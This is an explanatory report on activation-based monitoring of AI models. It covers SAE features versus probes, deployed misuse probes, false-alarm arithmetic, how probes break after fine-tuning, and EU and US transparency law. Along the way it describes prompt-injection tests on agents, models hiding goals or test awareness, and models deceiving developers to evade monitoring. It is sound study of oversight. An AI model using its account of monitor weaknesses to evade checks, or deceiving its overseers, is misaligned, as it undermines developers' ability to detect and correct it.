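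The detector runs on Llama 3.1 8B, which processes each message alongside Rakuten's main model. An SAE with 32,768 features processes the activations from a middle layer, and a classifier labels whether each token is part of personal data. For privacy reasons, Goodfire trained the classifier only on made-up messages in English and Japanese, then tested it on real ones.

Goodfire found that the probe reached an F1 of 96%, compared with 51% when the same Llama model acted as a text judge. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1 performed about as well as the probe when used as judges, but Goodfire found the probe about 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini and about 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1.

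Neither figure measures the value of features. The probe had training examples for this task and the judge had only instructions, which probably accounts for much of the gap between 96% and 51%. The savings come from running a small model instead of a large one, so an ordinary probe on Llama would save as much. Goodfire acknowledges that the savings apply to ordinary probes and that fine-tuning can also draw out the information that prompting misses.

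Goodfire also trained a detector by fine-tuning DeBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, on the same task. DeBERTa found exactly the right tokens as often as the SAE probe did. When detectors got credit for finding at least half of an item, such as most of an address, DeBERTa did better than the probe.

The SAE probe beat ordinary probes, which is the comparison that matters for judging features. Ordinary probes lost much more accuracy when moved from made-up messages to real ones. Attention probes held up better but still did worse than the SAE probe, even after extensive tuning. The SAE probe was also less affected by mislabelled training examples, although it had no advantage when the data were only in English.

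Goodfire was surprised by this and offers several possible reasons. The change from synthetic to real data may have been larger than in earlier tests, and Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support Japanese. The task was to find particular tokens, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues classified whole prompts. The SAE was also small for its model, which may have kept it from splitting concepts into too many pieces. Any of these could be right, so the result is a reason to try features on similar tasks, but not to expect them to outperform simpler monitors in general.

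The detector also uses activations from Llama rather than from the model that does the work. It classifies what a user wrote and can't reveal anything about why Rakuten's agent took an action.

### Rules built from named elements

Developers often train activation monitors on one broad category, such as hate speech. Such a monitor may also flag harmless conversations about ethnic cultures, and a reviewer can't easily see why. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, instead detect smaller elements of behaviour and combine them with rules. Their 23 elements include making threats, building trust, discussing taxes and telling someone to click on something. A tax scam is any conversation that includes both threats and taxation. The rule for phishing is:

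*create content* AND (*click or enter* OR *provide or give* OR *personal information*)

A rule triggers once its required elements have appeared in the conversation, and the reviewer can see which tokens contained them. An operator can write a new rule from existing elements without training anything.

GAVEL's elements somewhat resemble features, but they come from a trained classifier, so the method is closer to a set of probes. For each element, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write short examples, then told the monitored model to think about the element while revising them. They saved activations from the model's attention layers and trained a small network on them to recognize all 23 elements. GAVEL slows the model down by less than 1%.

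The main test used Mistral 7B, a small open model, and nine kinds of misuse. The harmless conversations were on closely related subjects, to make false alarms more likely. These are averages over the nine kinds:

| Monitor | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | under 1% |
| Activation classifier for broad categories | 0.97 | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4, which reads the text | 0.87 | 3% |
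| OpenAI's moderation tool, which reads the text | 0.69 | under 1% |

The comparison with the activation classifier is the most informative about the elements themselves. The classifier's higher false alarm rate comes mainly from phishing, where it wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless conversations and GAVEL flagged almost none. The two methods' AUROC scores are much closer than their false alarm rates, so part of the difference in false alarms may come from the threshold used for each method.

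GPT-4.1 wrote both the training examples and the test conversations, which may have made the test easier. On two collections of ordinary conversations, GAVEL raised false alarms in 0.8% of one and 8.8% of the other, a rate far too high for most uses.

GAVEL did no better than GPT-4 on plain text when Rozenfeld and colleagues told GPT-4 exactly what to look for. It did better when they surrounded the harmful content with harmless chatter. GPT-4's detection rate fell to 12% for conversations that encourage delusions and 15% for election propaganda, while GAVEL's stayed above 85% in every category. However, GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model would probably be less affected by the chatter.

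The clearest benefit of the rules is that people can read and criticize them. The rule for election propaganda, for example, is just "create content" and "electoral politics". A reader can see that a neutral summary of two candidates' policies might trigger it. The same flaw in an ordinary probe would be hidden in thousands of weights.

### Do monitors need the original activations?

A monitor can use activations and still depend mostly on what is already in the text. When a model reads a threat, its activations contain information about threats, but another run on the same text would produce that information too. Many people hope white-box monitoring can also find traces of why the model acted that are present in the original run and can't be recovered from the transcript.

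Oldfield, Im and colleagues tested this directly in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (October 2026). In one task, a model read an anecdote and decided whether its writer was in the wrong, after the user had hinted at an answer. In the other, it decided whether to accept a code change, and the data contained an instruction to accept it. The model had to answer in one token without writing any reasoning. The monitor then had to tell whether the answer would have differed without the hint or instruction.

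The monitor was a small set of extra weights added to the model that switched on only after the conversation ended. It could therefore draw on all the activations from the conversation without changing them. To check that it could use these activations, the researchers added a random direction to them, with either a positive or a negative sign. The monitor learned to report the sign, which nobody could infer from the text.

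They then trained separate monitors on the original run and on altered reruns. One rerun paraphrased the text. Another kept the words but put the whole conversation into a single message, and a third added a system prompt that described the conversation as a replay. All the monitors had to predict what had happened in the *original* run. These are the AUROC scores for the anecdotes:

| Basis for the prediction | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
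|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Same words in one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Same words, new system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Model's preference for its answer | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Asking the untrained model | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

Access to the original run improved on the best rerun in every model and on both tasks, but by at most 0.014. Even a single number did well, namely how much more likely the model was to give the hinted answer than the alternative. This makes sense because a hint is most likely to change an answer when the model is nearly undecided.

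On prompts where a paraphrase changed whether the hint had mattered, monitors of the original run did best in all four models, often by a larger margin than before. The single number did much worse on these prompts, with an AUROC up to 0.275 lower than on the others. Original activations may therefore matter most in close cases, where small details decide what a model does.

The small overall advantage doesn't mean a text judge could replace the monitors. Even the reruns used activations from the model under study, and Oldfield and colleagues trained every monitor on labelled examples. The tasks were also far simpler than monitoring a long agent transcript. But the result is still a reason for caution about any activation monitor with a high score. Its developers can't tell how much of the score depends on anything unique to the original computation unless they have tried the monitor on a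 rerun.

### Where features may still win

Features may be most useful for finding problems that nobody has specified, because an SAE doesn't require a target in advance. Researchers can compare two sets of transcripts, such as those from before and after a training run, and read the labels of the features that differ most.

The evidence that monitoring features works is mixed. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool that revealed the model's unstated awareness of tests was an NLA rather than an SAE, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an SAE helped little in the search for Haiku's hidden goal. Lists of differing features can also be full of features that respond to incidental wording, as Ma and colleagues found when studying reasoning.

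Features could still be worthwhile for discovering problems, even if they never produce the best monitor. If a feature leads researchers to a new problem, they can collect examples of it and train an ordinary probe to detect it.

Features might also show a reviewer why an alarm sounded. Suppose a violence monitor flags any conversation that scores 2.0 or higher, and one scores 2.6. An SAE probe can break that score down into 2.1 from "wounds and bleeding" and 0.5 from "knives". When the reviewer opens the conversation and finds a nurse asking how to stitch a cut, the reason for the false alarm is immediately clear. An ordinary probe would give only the total score, and perhaps the tokens that contributed most, without naming the concepts behind it.

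Such a list can be short. For harassment, Tillman and Mossing got competitive results with only ten features when they had plenty of training data. Goodfire describes the features in Rakuten's detector as very interpretable but leaves the results for future work. A text judge can also explain its alarms in words, but the explanation may not be faithful. The breakdown of an SAE probe's score is exact, though the feature labels may be wrong.

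The claim that features help reviewers still rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. To test it, researchers could give some reviewers the features and others only the score and the conversation, then compare how quickly and accurately they sort real problems from false alarms.

### Two research teams change direction

On December 1, 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had largely given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) propose working directly on problems that matter for safety and measuring progress on concrete stand-in tasks. They recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing, steering and reading the chain of thought, and developing more complicated ones only if those fail.

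The negative results on SAEs were part of the background to this change. The team also thought that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours" (quoted by Henry), meaning the behaviours of large models that act as agents and reason at length. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the decision, Nanda (2025) pointed to Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering had been more effective than complex methods.

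Anthropic's team described a similar shift on December 3, 2026. Its main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and working out how the parts interact. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now focuses more on work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misaligned behaviour that models don't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

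Anthropic's reasons have more to do with current safety needs than with features performing worse than simpler tools. Recent incidents raised questions about what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations, whether or not they use features.

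## What does it take to monitor a deployed model this way?

A monitor on a live service has to score each exchange while the user waits, decide whether to raise an alarm, and leave a record that someone can check later. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, by Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI (2026), describes such a monitor in enough detail to follow one exchange through it. Its probe is meant to detect people using the company's Beam model for cyberattacks.

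### One exchange, step by step

In one test conversation, a user tells an AI agent to overwrite a billing database with random bytes, and presents this as routine clean-up. As Beam processes each token, the probe takes the activation at one layer, which has 5,120 numbers, and compresses it to 64. These 64 numbers are unlabelled and are not SAE features. The probe then updates a running summary of the conversation and turns that summary into a harm score between 0 and 1. Each token's score can therefore also reflect earlier messages.

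The system raises an alert if any score crosses a threshold, with separate thresholds for requests and the model's replies. In this conversation, the probe raised one alert on the request and another while the agent was reasoning about the deletion and writing the command. The software can hold back each generated token until its score arrives, so the operator can stop an answer partway through.

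The alert sometimes comes late or not at all. At a setting meant to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations, the first alert came before or during the first harmful passage in 66% of harmful test conversations. It came later in 28%, and 6% never triggered one.

The probe has only about 350,000 weights, but running it slows the service a little. With 64 simultaneous users on four chips, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the probe on a separate fifth chip reduced the drop in output to 0.6%.

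A monitor built on SAE features has to compute the features before it can score them. For an activation of 8,192 numbers, an SAE with 131,072 features needs about 1.07 billion multiplications per token, while a linear probe needs 8,192. A model with 70 billion parameters does roughly 70 billion multiplications per token, so one SAE would add about 1.5%. But SAEs at all 80 layers would take more computation than the model itself.

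### Finding a short attack in a long prompt

A monitor also has to combine the scores of many tokens into one decision. If it averages them, a short harmful request in a long prompt barely affects the result. For example, if 20 tokens score +3 and the other 9,980 score −1, the average is −0.99. Taking the highest score avoids this problem, but a single odd token can then cause a false alarm, which is more likely in a long prompt.

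Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested several rules on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They hid requests for help with cyberattacks in very long prompts full of computer code, and compared these with harmless prompts of similar length. Their preferred probe takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest:

$$\text{score} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

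Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$, and $\alpha_j$ is a learned weight for how much that token should count. The real probe combines ten such scores. These are the results for four probes trained only on short prompts:

| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average of the whole prompt | 87.9% | 0.0% |
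| Highest single values | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the chips' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out.

### When almost every exchange is harmless

Suppose a company handles 10 million exchanges a day and 100 of them are harmful. Its monitor detects 95% of the harmful ones and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it flags one harmless exchange in 1,000. Each day it produces:

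- 100 × 0.95 = **95 true alarms**
- 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ **10,000 false alarms**

Fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real. If each alarm takes five minutes to review, the company needs about 105 people working eight-hour days to review them all. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000 without the monitor missing more real cases.

This hypothetical monitor is already slightly better than Reflection AI's probe. At the stricter of two settings, the probe flagged 0.09% of ordinary coding sessions but caught only 80% of the harmful conversations in the main test. At the looser setting, it flagged 0.56% of the coding sessions and caught 94% of the harmful conversations.

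Companies can reduce false alarms by sending flagged exchanges to a second, more expensive monitor. Suppose the second monitor confirms 90% of the true alarms and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones. That leaves about 86 true alarms and 100 false ones, which a small team could review. This assumes the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because a security teacher's question about malware, for example, might well set off both.

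Kramár and colleagues built a *cascade* of this kind with two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one count as attacks, and a language model classifies the rest. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. Because attacks are rare, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when choosing the thresholds.

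Reviewers also need to know which alerts to review first. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that prompts Claude to assess each conversation right after it replies. Claude gives the type of harm, a priority for human review and a one-sentence explanation. At a 1% false-positive rate, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It uses Claude's written assessment rather than a probe but, like a probe, it saves computation by reusing work the model has already done on the conversation.

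### Why a good score may not give a usable alarm

A monitor with a high AUROC can still fail at a strict threshold. Suppose it scores 100 harmless cases and 10 harmful ones, and six of the harmless cases score highest, followed by all the harmful ones and then the other 94 harmless ones. The AUROC is 0.94, but an operator who allows only five false alarms has to set the threshold above all 10 harmful cases, so the monitor catches none of them.

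Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a probe on an agent based on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, which used tools whose output contained malicious instructions. The probe read the agent's activations just after it received these instructions, to predict whether it would follow them. The agent tried each task ten times, and the probe had an AUROC of 0.922 across the attempts. But at a threshold meant to cause false alarms on 5% of tasks, the probe caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent followed the malicious instructions at least once.

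The false-alarm rate was also higher than intended. Thresholds meant to allow a 10% rate gave 18.7% for one monitor and 20.0% for another that also used the visible text. The exact figures are uncertain because the test had two fewer harmful tasks than the minimum Gao had set in advance. The test also ran every task ten times, which is a stress test rather than normal use.

Part of the difficulty is that an agent gives a monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. If each chance has probability $p$ and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in $n$ chances is

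$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 23% after five checks, 40% after ten and 64% after twenty. An operator who wants to limit false alarms per task therefore has to base the threshold on the false alarm rate over whole tasks. Alfano and colleagues did something similar by calibrating their probe on whole conversations.

Operators also need enough harmless examples to set a threshold. Suppose a threshold's true false-alarm rate is 5%. The chance that none of $m$ independent harmless test tasks crosses it is $0.95^m$, which falls below 5% only when $m$ reaches 59. So operators need at least 59 independent tasks to establish, with 95% confidence, a false-alarm rate of 5% or less. For the 0.1% rate in the invented example, the minimum is 2,995. Ten attempts at the same task don't count as ten independent examples. Another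 of Gao's tests had only 23 independent examples, too few even for a 10% limit, so the procedure set no threshold.

Even a well-supported threshold may not work on different data. At its 5% setting, the Reflection AI probe flagged 2.5% of harmless synthetic conversations, 6.9% of harmless conversations from real deployments, and about 19% of a small, difficult set from a security-testing company.

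In two simpler tests, monitors that combined activations with visible text caught 64% and 72% of cases at the 5% setting. None of the four tests met all of Gao's requirements for a usable alarm, but Gao doesn't conclude that activation monitors always fail.

### What developers have deployed

Google DeepMind has the clearest public record of using activation monitors in production. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed probes for cyber misuse now running in public versions of Gemini. The study covers only users' prompts, not Gemini's answers, and its probes did little to stop attackers who adapted their prompts.

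Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes could match a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation. Anthropic's later *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines linear probes with separate classifiers. It also describes a cascade in which the first stage sends suspicious exchanges to a second stage instead of refusing them, so the first stage can flag more traffic without blocking more users. According to the research round-up *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both now use cascades that start with a probe.

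OpenAI uses activation probes to look for misbehaviour by its own models. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as "layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring system. The later layers are a model that reviews activity, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response.

None of these probes uses SAE features. Alfano and colleagues compare the designs:

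| Developer | What the probe does with each activation | How it combines tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Linear score | Moving average |
| Google DeepMind | Small neural network | Weighted average in a sliding window, then the maximum |
| OpenAI | Small neural network | Weighted average that favours recent tokens |
| Reflection AI | Small neural network | Running summary |

Rakuten's personal-data detector remains an exception. Plain probes suit these companies because they already know which harms they want to detect and can produce labelled examples. Reflection AI trained on more than a million labelled passages, and its results were still improving as it added more.

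Developers also have to keep the monitor running. According to OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in, which Henry quotes, the company's current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day beforehand, but it wasn't running at the time.

### When the model changes

A probe is trained on one version of a model, but companies often update their models. They may *quantize* a model, storing its numbers less precisely to save memory, or *fine-tune* it with further training. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested what happens when the model is updated but the probe is not.

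Duan trained linear probes on two small open models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests the model should refuse. The test covered 12 kinds of update and several layers, for a total of 2,520 comparisons. A "large drop" is a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05, and a probe with an AUROC below 0.70 counts as unusable:

| Update | Large drop | Unusable |
|---|---|---|
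| Quantization (three kinds) | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 43% | 13.75% |
| LoRA with the new weights merged into the model | 43% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA, which fine-tunes a quantized model | 54% | 13.75% |

Personal-information probes were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of comparisons, versus 8% for refusal probes. Small changes in AUROC could also hide bigger losses in detection at strict thresholds. For the high-stakes probes, the median fall in AUROC was 0.014, but the median fall in detection at a 1% false-positive rate was nearly 12 percentage points.

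Fine-tuning mostly shifted the relevant information in the activations rather than erasing it. Probes retrained on the updated model recovered most of the lost performance. A less demanding repair, which realigns the activations without new labelled examples, worked in all 111 cases that needed it. Duan recommends checking monitors after every round of fine-tuning, starting with those most likely to fail. It is partly possible to predict which ones these are before the update.

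The study covers only linear probes on two fairly small models. An SAE is also trained on one version of a model, so its features and labels would need similar checks. Models may also change their activations in ways that weaken a monitor, and Alfano and colleagues leave open how well their probe would work if that happened.

### What to store

A record of the active features takes much less space than the activation they were computed from. Suppose an SAE has 64 active features on a token, and each is stored in 6 bytes, 4 for the feature's number and 2 for its strength. The record then takes 384 bytes per token per layer. A raw activation of 8,192 two-byte numbers takes 16,384 bytes, about 43 times as much.

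The difference matters at scale. If each of the 10 million daily exchanges includes a 500-token answer, one day's storage would be:

| What the company keeps | Every answer | Flagged answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Text, at 4 bytes per token | 20 GB | 0.02 GB |
| Features at one layer | 1.9 TB | 1.9 GB |
| Raw activations at one layer | 82 TB | 83 GB |

Researchers sometimes collect raw activations in bulk. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes gathering 3 billion of them overnight from the open model Kimi K2 Thinking. At 16,384 bytes each, they would take up about 49 TB. That may be reasonable for training an SAE, but it would be expensive to repeat every day.

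Saved features take up less space than full activations, but they leave out the reconstruction error, so nobody can use them to recover the exact activations or reliably run a new probe later. The text takes up even less space, and investigators can recalculate the activations from it. The most practical policy is therefore probably to keep the exact text, the model, and the monitor's scores and thresholds, and to save features only for flagged exchanges. Saving features for every exchange makes more sense if the company wants to search past traffic for problems it hasn't yet defined.

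### Who can read the activations

The developer of a closed model can read all its activations. Ordinary users and businesses that use the model through the developer's interface normally get only text, so they cannot run a probe on the model or check the developer's own monitor.

A business that runs an open-weight model has the same access as a developer, so it can install its own probes. It can also run a small open model alongside a closed one and read the small model's activations, much as Rakuten's detector does. Those activations can show what the text contains, but not what happened inside the closed model.

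Outside auditors depend on what the developer lets them see. Henry notes that METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices on the Hugging Face investigation but could not query the main model. A developer could give auditors more access without handing over the weights, for example by running their probes on its own computers and returning the scores. The auditors would still have to trust that the developer had used the right model and the right text.

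### The privacy of stored records

Labels make a stored list of feature numbers easy to search, so the list is more sensitive than it looks. A company could use such lists to find everyone who had discussed a pregnancy, a debt or a crime, even after it had deleted the conversations.

Activations can also carry personal information more directly. Before any updates, the personal-information probes in Duan's study distinguished prompts that contained such information from those that didn't with a median AUROC of 0.85. This doesn't mean that someone could recover a name or address from an activation. But natural language autoencoders already turn activations into text, though not always accurately, so treating stored activations as anonymous would be unwise.

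Protecting privacy may also make a monitor less accurate. Kramár and colleagues used ordinary Gemini traffic only after removing personal information, and Rakuten trained its detector on synthetic messages. But Alfano and colleagues found real traffic harder to monitor than synthetic data. At the strict setting, their probe caught 73% of harmful conversations from real deployments and 92% of synthetic ones, even though they trained it on both.

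False alarms are a privacy problem too, because each one may lead a stranger to read a harmless conversation. In the invented example, if the company reviewed every alarm from the first monitor, about 99% of the exchanges its staff read would be harmless.

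## What do transparency laws require, and could feature records satisfy them?

None of the main transparency laws in the EU or the United States requires a company to record which features were active in a model, but feature records could help with some of the duties these laws create. Depending on the system, a company may have to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, document how the system works, keep logs so that people can oversee it, or explain a decision to the person affected.

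The most detailed rules are in the EU's AI Act, which dates from 2024 and applies in stages. Its strictest requirements are for *high-risk* systems, such as those that rate people's creditworthiness or sort job applications. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system, from the *deployer*, which uses it. If a bank buys a system for rating loan applicants, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

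### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026, but a few days beforehand the European Parliament and Council postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus. Its preamble gives delays to technical standards and national authorities as the main reasons. The rules now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit ratings, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

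The postponement covers only three sections of the Act. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows, the general start date is still August 2, 2026. These are the dates for the rules discussed below, including the GDPR, the EU's data protection law:

| Rule | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B | Give specific reasons for refusing credit | 1970s |
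| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Explain automated decisions | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Chapter V | Document general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish safety plans and report incidents | January 1, 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Tell people about AI and mark its output | August 2, 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explain decisions based on high-risk systems | August 2, 2026, but with doubtful effect so far |
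| New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety plans and report incidents | January 1, 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 | Logs, instructions and human oversight for high-risk systems | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |

Some systems will be exempt from the high-risk rules even after 2027. According to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that starts using a system in November 2027 could therefore avoid the rules until it makes such a change. Replacing the underlying language model would probably qualify, and banks that rely on commercial models may have to do this fairly often because developers retire old versions.

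### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Article 50 covers four situations, according to the law firm Reed Smith: AI that interacts directly with people, AI that generates synthetic content, systems that recognize emotions or sort people by biometric data, and deepfakes or AI-written text on matters of public interest. For example, a chatbot's provider must design it so that users know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), these duties apply whether or not the system is high-risk. Providers of older generative systems had until December 2, 2026 to start marking their output.

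Feature records are irrelevant to disclosing that a chatbot is an AI. The company knows this without looking at any activations, and a list of features would not help a user who wants to know it.

However, monitoring a model's features could bring a system under one of these rules. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include their voices. If a company used a "distressed speaker" feature in a voice assistant to flag upset callers, it might have to tell them it was doing so. A similar feature that responds only to typed text would fall outside the definition.

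### Documenting a system

Article 13 is probably the closest the AI Act comes to requiring interpretability. Under the official text (European Commission, *Article 13*), high-risk systems must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight measures.

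The instructions have to describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose system lacks this ability doesn't seem to have a clear duty to add it. The provider still has to make the output clear enough for deployers to use properly. For a credit-rating system, it could explain what a score of 52 means, how often the system is wrong and which applications the system handles badly.

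The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* lists explainability techniques among the engineering practices that can help providers comply with several parts of Article 13. Features could be among these techniques. But the instructions must be correct and comprehensible to the deployer, so a provider that offered feature records would also have to say how reliable they are. That could be awkward, since experts found good labels on only about half the features of one SAE. A bank employee would also find a score harder to interpret if it came with hundreds of features per token.

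Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate documentation duties. They have to describe a model's design, training and testing, and give useful information to companies that build on it. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

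A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet these duties. Developers who sign its safety chapter commit to a state-of-the-art framework for managing risk, and the code defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice (METR, 2025). The code also calls for evaluators to have adequate access to the model, including its activations where appropriate. It doesn't require feature records, but if reading activations becomes a standard part of evaluating models, signatories could have to do it even if the law doesn't change.

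The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can request documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When it evaluates a model, it may ask for access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including source code. That wording seems broad enough to cover activations. If so, the Commission could run its own probes and SAEs on a model even though nobody has to keep a record of its features.

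The AI Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive powers over most systems built by the same company or group that developed the underlying general-purpose model. A bank that builds a system on another company's model stays under national supervision. The authority that investigates a refused loan may therefore have no direct power over the company that holds the model's weights.

Two US states have laws requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety information. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and is due to apply from January 1, 2027. Many developers had already published safety policies voluntarily. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts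 twelve companies that had done so.

Both laws also require developers to report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Under SB 53, these include cases outside testing where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Activations could help a developer decide whether a model had deceived it or made a mistake. But when Anthropic investigated Mythos 5, it found its readings of activations inconclusive on their own, and the investigation took longer than the 15 days California allows.

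SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore violate this prohibition by publishing feature records with no worrying activations as proof that its model has no dangerous intentions, because such records can't prove this.

### Keeping logs for human oversight

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to allow for the "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article specifies minimum contents only for the logs of systems that identify people remotely, such as face recognition cameras. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match, and who checked the results.

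All of these entries describe how people used the system and what it produced, not what happened inside a model, so a provider can apparently comply without recording any activations.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are still not enough when people and AI systems work together. It traces many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation and weak oversight, and proposes logging more of the interaction between the person and the system. If a reviewer approves 300 refusals in an hour, a regulator would probably learn more from a log showing this than from 300 feature records.

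Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers should be able to understand a system's limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The article mentions "interpretation tools" as an aid to interpreting output. Feature records could be such a tool, but nobody has yet shown that they help reviewers make better decisions.

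Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Deployers who use a high-risk system listed in Annex III to make, or help make, decisions about people must also tell those people.

The storage needed to keep features for six months depends on the scale. In the invented example of a service with 10 million exchanges a day, features from one layer would take up about 350 TB, compared with about 3.7 TB for the text. But a bank that processes 200 loan applications a day, each 5,000 tokens long, would need only about 70 GB. Storage therefore isn't a good reason for a small deployer to reject feature records.

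### Explaining a decision under EU law

The GDPR limits decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement and that significantly affect someone. Article 15(1)(h) gives the person affected a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her a bad risk. When she asked why, the agency gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good.

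An expert appointed by an Austrian court said the agency should disclose the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert said the agency should also provide a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's own, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice instead held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this. But the agency couldn't use the complexity of its system as an excuse for not explaining it, and it had to explain why the actual result differed from the one it had given CK.

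The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain a credit profile by telling the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is very close to a causal test, in which the company changes one fact in the application, runs the system again and sees whether the outcome changes.

Feature records alone would fail the Court's standard. A list of the active features on every token is longer and harder to understand than a formula, and an attribution graph is a partial description of the steps. The word "actually" in the standard means that a simple explanation must also be true. Features could help a company work out what its system did, but the company would then have to explain it in plain words.

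Keeping feature records could also create new duties. The Court noted that personal data a company generates itself can fall within the GDPR. If a bank stores a record that a "pregnancy" feature was active on someone's application, the record is probably personal data, and the applicant might have a right to see it. Even if the label is wrong, the record might also count as health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly.

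### The AI Act's own right to an explanation

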